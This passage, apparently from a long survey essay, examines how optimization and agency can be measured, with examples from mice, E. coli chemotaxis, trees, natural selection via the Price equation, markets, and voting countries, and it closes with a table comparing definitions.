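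Altair's reply answers the objection, but complete knowledge causes another problem. In a deterministic world, an observer who knew everything would know whether the room would be tidy without the robot. The baseline probability would be 0 or 1, and the robot's score would be infinite or zero. Intermediate scores require some uncertainty, though it needn't be the observer's. One participant suggested a controlled experiment in which the same messy room is set up once with the robot and once without it. If an experimenter repeats this with many different rooms, the baseline becomes a frequency that anyone can check, although someone still has to choose the rooms.

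Altair also replied that the bits measure how much optimization there is and don't define it. On his definition, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering, which requires no baseline. Similarly, we can measure an object's length without defining "object" as a thing that has length. But whether a system counts as optimizing then depends on the ordering, and any system that changes moves up some ordering. Another commenter imagined an ordering that ranks obeying the laws of physics above a vast number of ways to break them. If there were a million such ways and we only counted outcomes, a rock would score about 20 bits for obeying the laws of physics. To avoid this, we have to consider what would have happened anyway.

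The choice of baseline matters less if we measure optimization by the gain in expected utility. In the earlier choice between a certain utility of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 4, Yudkowsky's averaged score was higher for the gamble when the baseline made the three outcomes equally likely. If the baseline instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the safe action scores 2.32 bits and the gamble 1.66, so the ranking reverses. A new baseline can't reverse a ranking by gain in expected utility, because it changes both gains by the same amount. People therefore have to agree on a baseline to say how much a system optimizes, but not to say which of two systems with the same goal in the same surroundings optimizes more.

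### A taco in the desert

Comparisons between different surroundings are harder. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Suppose someone who wandered at random for an hour would find one with probability 1/2 in the city and 1/1,000 in the desert. A person who gets a taco then scores 1 bit in the city and about 10 bits in the desert. The commenter found it odd that optimization power depends so much on a person's surroundings. This is less odd if the score describes an achievement, since a climber achieves more on a harder mountain. But we can't use such a score to decide which of two climbers is better unless they climb the same mountain.

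We could try to score the system alone by averaging over many environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence this way, as the average reward a system earns across all computable environments, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. These weights depend on the programming language, because program length does. For a single string of data, the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits.

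In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of language can greatly change the intelligence scores. Suppose an environment behaves normally while the system follows some computable rule, such as "always go left", but gives no further reward once the system breaks it. In a language where this environment has a very short program, it gets most of the weight, so a system that always goes left scores close to the maximum. An agent that is ideal under one language can score close to the minimum under another.

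Such languages are contrived, and a definition of a "natural" language might exclude them, but Leike and Hutter saw no satisfactory definition in sight. The observer's choice of language can therefore still decide the result. The score would instead describe the system if someone found such a definition and proved that all natural languages rank systems in nearly the same order.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

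*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that every variable in a causal model is a perfectly rational agent if its utility function is constant, since nothing it could do would be better. This description makes no false predictions because it makes no predictions at all. We can also invent a utility function that rewards exactly what a system does, but it predicts every action only because it already specifies the behaviour.

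Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also changes its policy in response to some change elsewhere in the model. This excludes a rock of fixed size. But the definition doesn't require the utility function to explain the change. A hinge that rusts in a damp climate moves differently when someone pushes it, so it would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function.

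Another remedy is to penalize complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues, who compare "agent" with "device" descriptions, suggest halving a goal's initial probability for every extra bit needed to state it. They note that if the penalty for devices also depends on computing time, everything may look like an agent, because a device description is penalized for the time it takes to compute the actions, while an agent description is not penalized for planning them. To correct for this, they suggest counting each bit of the goal twice. For a 10-bit goal, this divides the odds in favour of "agent" by 1,024. A correction that large would have reversed their conclusion that the triangle that went straight to a balloon was an agent, where the odds were 940 to 1. A penalty can exclude absurd goals, but in closer cases the result depends on how large we make the penalty.

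More observation doesn't always help to tell an agent from a device. If a device can be any program, it can be a program that computes what an agent with a given goal would do. The device description is then longer than the agent description only by the length of that program, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description.

MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude the system's own actions from the goal. But if the goal can refer to the mouse's position, the left-going mouse still gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the left. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested excluding any utility function that eventually assigns the same value to everything that can still happen. This rules out constant functions, but also goals that a system can complete, such as eating a particular piece of cheese.

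We could also require robustness, by choosing the goal in advance and then changing the surroundings. If an experimenter crosses the passages, the mouse with a fixed reflex to go left ends up on the right, so "be on the left" no longer fits. "Move left" still fits, so we also have to rule out goals about the system's own actions. Combining the two requirements seems the best remedy, because we can't just copy the goal from past behaviour if it has to predict results in new settings. The observer still has to choose the outcomes and the disturbances.

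To show that goals belong to systems, someone would have to prove that every reasonable choice of outcomes and disturbances gives the same answer about whether a system has a goal and which goal it has. The sniffing mouse already shows that the answer about which goal can differ, because its behaviour fits both seeking cheese and avoiding it. But the mouse is an agent under both descriptions, so observers might still agree on whether a system has a goal.

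### Where the system ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure agency only relative to a reference frame. A frame specifies the system's boundary, what makes the system the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Whether a mouse that always follows the cheese is adaptive also depends on the frame, because the mouse changes its movements when the cheese moves but never changes its rule.

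Moving the boundary between a system and its surroundings can also change a score. Suppose the ordinary mouse makes mistakes only because its eyes are wrong a fifth of the time, and its brain always sends it where the eyes indicate. If the system is the whole mouse, its movements carry 0.28 bits about its surroundings, here the position of the cheese. If the system is only the brain, the eyes are part of the surroundings, and the movements carry 1 bit about the eyes' signal.

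A quantity can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and adding the train's speed converts the first answer into the second. The difference between two passengers' speeds is also the same in both frames.

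Agency partly fits this comparison. Observers who agree on a definition, a boundary and a goal can calculate the same score. In the example of the eyes, they can also convert between frames by calculating the 0.28 bits from the 1 bit and the eyes' error rate, but nobody has a general rule for such conversions. Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work. They argue that many systems get different verdicts in different frames, but other systems could still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame.

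An AI system with an actor and a critic can be modelled in detail as two agents, or more coarsely as a single reward-seeking agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple one-step case that the coarser model is a faithful summary of the detailed one, so an observer doesn't have to decide which is right.

The other result is that if the parts of a supposed agent never change their policies in response to changes elsewhere, a faithful summary can't make the whole a non-trivial agent, provided that the summary keeps all of the whole's inputs distinct. Without that condition, a fixed policy can seem to change. For example, an animal might have a fixed reflex that makes it jump at red light but not at green. If an observer records both colours as "light", the animal will seem to change its policy whenever red light becomes more common.

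A more general theorem of this kind, covering changes of boundary as well as detail, would show which verdicts don't depend on the frame. If two frames predicted a system equally well but led to conflicting verdicts, and neither frame could be converted into the other, that would be evidence that agency is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, and Hallgren would weigh accuracy against the complexity of the description. Both standards are sensible, but the best frame would then depend on what an observer wants to predict.

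### Agency as a social relation

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to something in their dealings with it, not a property of an individual system. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denied that agency is a measurable quantity, and the sociologist Fabian Anicker, who with colleagues asks when people start to treat AI systems as agents. They also cite a study in which some people saw a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

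Timaite and Castelle use an account that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. They examined six definitions from 1990s AI research. All six included control, but only one included any form of accountability. They worry that companies could escape blame by calling their products agents.

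Some sociologists accept degrees of agency. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a model by Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer with three levels: having effects, choosing among alternatives in response to context, and acting with a purpose. People often merely attribute purpose to a system, but the first two levels resemble properties that empowerment and mutual information measure.

The social view is convincing about accountability. Whether the driver or the manufacturer is accountable for a self-driving car's crash depends on law and custom, and no measurement of the car could settle it. But calling a mouse an agent doesn't change where it goes when someone crosses the passages. Because the formal definitions are about what a system will do and the social view is about how people treat it, they conflict only if someone infers one from the other, for example by arguing that a system with a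 higher MEG score deserves more blame.

Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their test with human judgements, which could show how closely the agency it measures is related to the agency people attribute. If people in many cultures attributed agency to the systems that score highly, and changed their minds when the scores changed, their judgements would seem to roughly measure a property of the systems. If their judgements instead varied with law and custom while the scores stayed the same, the word "agency" would refer to two different things.

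## Cells, plants, natural selection, markets and other groups

The mouse is invented, so we know its probabilities exactly, but we have to measure the probabilities for a real organism. Researchers have done this in detail for *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that swims towards certain chemicals, called attractants.

### A bacterium climbing a gradient

*E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims fairly straight at about 23 micrometres per second, and tumbles, in which it turns in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises, the cell's kinase enzymes become less active, and it tends to run for longer before it tumbles. Runs up the gradient therefore tend to last longer than runs down, so the cell slowly drifts towards higher concentrations even though it can't steer.

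Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information *E. coli* cells acquire about changes in attractant concentration and how fast they use it to climb the gradient. They couldn't use ordinary mutual information, because a cell's own swimming changes the concentration it meets, so movement and concentration are correlated even for a cell that doesn't respond to the attractant. They therefore split the mutual information into two transfer entropies, one in each direction. The transfer entropy from one variable to another is how much the first variable's past improves predictions of the second, beyond what the second's own past provides. Only the transfer entropy from concentration to behaviour can help a cell climb.

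They proved that this information rate limits the climbing speed:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

Here v is the climbing speed, v₀ is the swimming speed, I is the information rate in bits per second, and D measures how quickly a cell drifts off course during a run. F depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles and is 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, four times as much information allows only twice the speed.

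To find I, Mattingly and colleagues tracked swimming cells to measure how quickly the concentration changes for a cell in a gradient. They then stuck other cells to glass, repeatedly raised or lowered the attractant by 10%, and used a fluorescent signal to measure how the kinases responded. They also recorded how much the kinases fluctuate at constant concentration. Because the stuck cells couldn't swim, their behaviour no longer affected the concentration they were exposed to, much as Bostock's definition cuts the link between a thermostat and a room.

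In gradients where the concentration rose by roughly 10% to 50% per millimetre, the kinases gained between 0.002 and 0.035 bits of information per second. A run lasts about a second, and it would take 1 bit to determine whether the cell was swimming up or down the gradient. A mouse whose movements carried 0.01 bits about the cheese would go towards it only 56% of the time. The cells still climbed at about 2% to 8% of their swimming speed, which was 66% of the limit for the information they had. Since the limit grows with the square root of the information, a perfectly efficient cell could have climbed as fast with 44% of the information.

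In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) investigated why the information rate is so low. Attractant molecules reach a cell at random moments, which limits what any sensor could learn from them. In shallow gradients, the cells acquired only about a hundredth of the information this limit allows, because of noise in their own chemistry, whereas biophysicists had long supposed that bacteria come close to the limit. *E. coli* gathers very little information, though it uses what it gathers well.

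Information that flows from behaviour to concentration also helps a cell climb a gradient, but the cell can climb without it. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (Chen, Leighton and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which a cell either runs or tumbles and faces either up or down the gradient. If the cell is 25 times as likely to start tumbling when it faces down, and runs lose their direction a tenth as fast as tumbles do, the cell spends 51 percentage points more of its time running up than running down. If runs lose their direction as fast as tumbles, no information flows from behaviour to concentration, but the difference is still 17 points. Without information flowing from concentration to behaviour, the cell can't climb at all. A score that combines both flows also predicted how well real bacteria, worms and flies navigated.

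Das and ten Wolde (2026) show in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* that a cell can have high information in both directions between sensing and actuation and still navigate badly if it responds too strongly. In their model of a cell near a peak in concentration, such a cell overshoots the peak. They also find that transfer entropy determines performance exactly only if it accounts for the whole past, whereas Chen and colleagues estimate it from one step at a time.

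These measurements don't show that a single cell would pass the causal test for agency. If the attractant became useless to the cell, nothing in the pathway from kinases to tumbles would stop the cell from climbing its gradient. In this respect the cell is like the mouse with a fixed reflex, although the cell's descendants could evolve a different response.

### A tree with no part that steers

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint imagines a sealed block of space, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and one tree. Nearly all possible arrangements of the same atoms are just gas. Yet whether the tree starts as a seed, a sapling or a stump, it tends to grow as large as it can, limited by how far it can transport sugars. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not this tendency.

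It is hard to say which part of the block steers the tree's growth. Flint rules out natural selection, which explains how such a tree came to exist but isn't in the block and doesn't drive this tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, so changing a few would hardly affect the tree, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. To give the tree a different target, such as leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

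The argument about copies is weaker than it looks, because backups can hide a part's importance. If changing all the copies of the DNA together changes the target, the DNA stores the target, as a thermostat's dial does. But DNA can't lift water or catch light, so Flint is right that no part of the tree does the optimizing alone. We can still credit the tree as a whole with the optimizing, because if someone replaced it with a dead log, the soil and air would no longer tend towards a full-grown tree.

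Yudkowsky's score is less helpful here because it depends on the baseline. A full-grown tree is extremely improbable if the baseline is a random arrangement of atoms, but quite likely if the baseline is a healthy seed in good soil.

### Natural selection as a covariance

Natural selection did help to produce the tree over many generations. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) leaves the short proof as an exercise.

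Divide a population into types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring per member. The average number of offspring is w̄, so the type's share of the next generation is

qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

Offspring may differ from their parents, so let their trait value be zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The average trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ

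In the first sum the shares change and the trait values don't, which is why *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) identifies it with selection. The second sum is the effect of differences between parents and offspring. Substituting for qᵢ′ in the first sum gives

Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

because a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. If the trait passes on unchanged, this is the whole of the change.

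Suppose half of a large population of mice go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.5. A mouse has two offspring if it eats and none if it goes hungry, so the two types leave 1.6 and 1 offspring on average. The covariance between accuracy and offspring is 0.045. Dividing this by the overall average of 1.3 offspring gives about 0.035, so average accuracy rises from 0.65 to about 0.685. If every mouse were also 0.05 less accurate than its parent, average accuracy would fall to about 0.635, even though selection still favoured accuracy.

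The equation needs only the covariance because it describes the change in an average. If the largest and smallest mice both left more offspring than the rest, the covariance between size and number of offspring could be zero, and the average size would stay the same while the population became more varied. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations* (2012) emphasizes that describing selection as a covariance merely expresses an algebraic relation. The equation doesn't show why a trait and fitness are correlated. A harmless trait that happens to be common among accurate mice will spread with them, and so will the traits of mice that were simply lucky.

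We can also measure selection in bits. If the trait is the logarithm of fitness, the selection term equals D(q′‖q) + D(q‖q′), the sum of the divergences between the old and new shares in both directions. For the mice, this is 0.08 bits. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) describes selection as a transfer of information about the environment to the population. On this view, the mix of types plays part of the role of a belief, because it comes to depend on the state of the world.

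But this is a record of the conditions that earlier generations met, not a forecast. Suppose the cheese switches sides every generation. After a generation with cheese on the left, left-going mice are more common, but the cheese is now on the right and they will starve. A breeder who had noticed the pattern would have favoured right-going mice. Selection can't do this, because the covariance involves only offspring that have already been born. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation, in its most abstract form, doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection.

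### Whether evolution or organisms maximize anything

Biologists often treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its fitness. To justify this practice, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen started from the Price equation and proved links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimization problem in which each organism must find the strategy with the highest fitness. Every organism has found that strategy if and only if selection doesn't change any gene frequency and no alternative strategy could spread.

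The philosopher Samir Okasha, writing with Cédric Paternotte, objected that these links hold even when strong genetic constraints prevent organisms from adapting well. The links describe what is true once organisms have the best strategies, but don't show that selection will lead organisms to those strategies. In his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha defends treating organisms as agents when all their traits contribute to a single goal. He finds it much harder to justify treating natural selection itself as an agent, partly because selection doesn't always increase average fitness.

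Average fitness can fall, for example when mice meet in pairs and each is either a sharer or a thief. Two sharers have three offspring each and two thieves have one each. When a thief meets a sharer, the thief has four and the sharer has none. Thieves always do better than sharers, so they take over, and the average falls from three offspring to one.

The Price equation shows where the loss comes from. If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. In a population that is half thieves, selection adds 0.125 to average fitness. But as thieves become more common, each type's fitness falls by 0.375, so average fitness drops by 0.25 overall. This happens even though every thief does the best it can given what the others do, which supports Okasha's view that organisms are better candidates for maximizing agents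 than selection is.

Natural selection still passes the causal test more easily than most organisms do, because it would eventually reverse the mouse's fixed reflex if the passages stayed crossed. So a process can adapt to the effects of what it produces without maximizing any fixed quantity.

### Whether a market is an optimizer

A market with consistent prices resembles an agent in one respect, which is that nobody can drain resources from it through a series of trades that returns everything else to where it began. The whole market still may not act as a single optimizer, because its choices can depend on something that can't be seen in its prices.

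Suppose Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms she owns, and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m. They trade until the price settles at one pepper per mushroom. Alice then holds two peppers for every mushroom, and Bob the reverse. An outsider now offers 3,000 peppers for 900 mushrooms, all or nothing. If Alice has 2,000 peppers and 1,000 mushrooms and Bob has almost nothing, the market refuses, because Alice would have only 100 mushrooms left. If Bob has 1,000 peppers and 2,000 mushrooms and Alice has almost nothing, the market accepts. The price is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on which of them is rich.

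Any shopper's choices depend on what she already has, but the market's choices can also depend on who owns what. Suppose the market contains 3,000 peppers and 3,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market will give an outsider 100 mushrooms for 100 peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, it will make the opposite trade. No utility function that depends only on the totals can explain both trades.

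A better reply is that the market's preferences are about who owns what. The difficulty is that Alice and Bob can each veto a trade. Suppose an outsider offers one trade in which Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and another in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market misses a net gain of two peppers. An agent whose utility increases with peppers would accept both.

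Alice and Bob could do so too if they agreed to each take one of the extra peppers. They might manage it even without side payments. For example, if a coin toss decides which of them is offered a million dollars at a cost of one dollar to the other, both gain on average by agreeing beforehand that whoever gets the offer will take it. To reach such agreements in general, they need some idea of a fair division, because their utilities have no common unit.

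The dispute is therefore about what the traders can arrange. People who negotiate well could make a market behave like one agent, but strangers who see only prices may miss sure gains. Either way, voluntary trade is optimization in the broad sense, because it moves the market to allocations that somebody prefers and nobody objects to. But this criterion leaves many pairs of allocations unranked, so it gives the market less of a goal than a utility function would.

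### Treating a country as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues, who showed that an actor and a critic can together count as one agent, give a general test for whether a group is an agent. The test uses a detailed model of the members, a simpler model in which the group makes a single decision, and a translation from changes in the first model to changes in the second. The simpler model is valid if, after every change that the translation covers, both models give the same probabilities for what the group does. The group is a collective agent if its decision in the simpler model is always the best one for some utility function. Its members don't need a leader or a shared goal.

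Their worked example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their countries pollute. Each citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, by lowering a. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form. For comparison, they also predicted that nothing would change.

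| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Median vote | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Random dictator | 5.08 | 4.65 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule chooses the level with the highest total utility and charges voters for the utility others lose because of their votes, so that they have no reason to lie. Its good result is unsurprising, because adding up the citizens' utilities adds up their values of a, b and d, which gives a total with the same form as one citizen's utility. The median vote is more informative because it nearly behaves like a single agent even though nothing guarantees that it will.

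Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen sets the level. Treating the country as an agent then gives worse predictions than assuming no change. Much of this error probably comes from the random choice, which a single predicted number can't capture. The formal definition compares whole probability distributions, so it would test this rule more fairly than the simulation did.

The market for peppers and mushrooms fails the test if its utility depends only on the totals, because moving wealth from Alice to Bob changes its trades in a way the simpler model can't represent. A utility function that depends on who owns what could give a different result.

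### Agents made of agents

Jørgensen and colleagues' example models either the citizens or the countries as the agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a theory that can describe both levels together, for cases where it is useful to treat both a whole and its parts as agents. He has three requirements. The whole and its parts should be the same kind of mathematical object, so that agents combine into an agent rather than, say, a contract. These objects should have something like goals. The theory should also be able to describe real conflicts between levels, such as a company that wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people had learned a good deal from war and board games about cooperation and threats but had no common mathematics for them.

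In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told Filan why he thinks existing theories aren't enough. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences determine a group's decision, but it can't easily describe what the group wants from its members. Models of markets include influence in both directions, but only through trade, and real participants also make deals outside the market. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow flexible divisions of the world into agent and environment, but they don't include goals. Kulveit finds active inference more promising because it describes everything at every level as a kind of belief.

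Kulveit uses cults and cancer to show what can go wrong between levels. A cult takes agency away from its members, while in cancer a part of the body stops cooperating with the whole. Cancer violates Okasha's condition that an organism's traits serve a single goal, so a theory of this kind could also help explain when an organism counts as one agent. Kulveit's interest is partly in AI. Developers and users give AI systems conflicting goals, and he thinks nobody has a satisfactory account of how a system should combine them. He also worries that companies could gradually replace human thinking with AI and remain agents while the people in them lose influence.

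One reader of *Hierarchical Agency* was not convinced that the hierarchy is so important, but agreed that we need to know when a group counts as one agent and suggested a test. A decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the only best choice. By this test, two agents can each act with intent without forming a third agent. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each toss can show intent, because a player who wants to match the other might believe that the other would anticipate any fixed choice and do the opposite. The pair of tosses can't show collective intent, because it is a mixture of four fixed results and at least one of those must be as good as the mixture, so the mixture can't be the only best choice.

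This test meets Kulveit's first requirement, since it applies in the same way to one player or to both, but it can't describe a group that wants to change its members. Kulveit has no equations yet. His argument identifies a real gap, but it is not yet clear whether one theory can cover cells, companies and cults.

The table compares these systems, and three of the earlier test cases, under five definitions.

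| System | Reaches an improbably good outcome | Converges on a target | Carries information into action | Adapts if its effects change | A goal predicts its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a gradient | Yes, compared with random swimming | Yes | Yes, about 0.01 bits per second | Disputed: the cell's response is fixed, but its descendants' may evolve | Disputed: a simple rule for tumbling may predict it as well |
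| Tree | Disputed: unlikely for loose atoms, likely for a healthy seed | Yes | Yes, it responds to light and water | Disputed: it adjusts its growth, but in ways it inherited | Disputed: "reach full size" predicts the result but not the shape |
| Natural selection | Disputed: it can lower average fitness | Disputed: the best traits can change as the population does | Yes, through the shares of types | Yes, over generations | Disputed: it fits organisms better than selection itself |
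| Market | Disputed: traders' gains have no common unit | Disputed: where trade stops depends on who was rich | Yes, through its traders | Yes, if its traders adapt | Disputed: it may require traders who can bargain |
| Country that maximizes its citizens' total utility | Yes, for its own citizens | Yes, if it votes again after a disturbance | Yes, it responds to other countries | Yes | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | Disputed: unlikely at random, expected under gravity | Yes | Disputed: the slope guides it, but it has no separate action | Disputed: a new slope changes where it stops, but only by pushing it | Disputed: physics predicts its whole path |
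| Cap on a bottle | Disputed: it keeps water in, but only by being rigid | No | No | No | No |
| Liver, with money as the target | Disputed: its owner needs it to earn, but needs much else too | Disputed: Flint would judge only the whole system | No | No | No |
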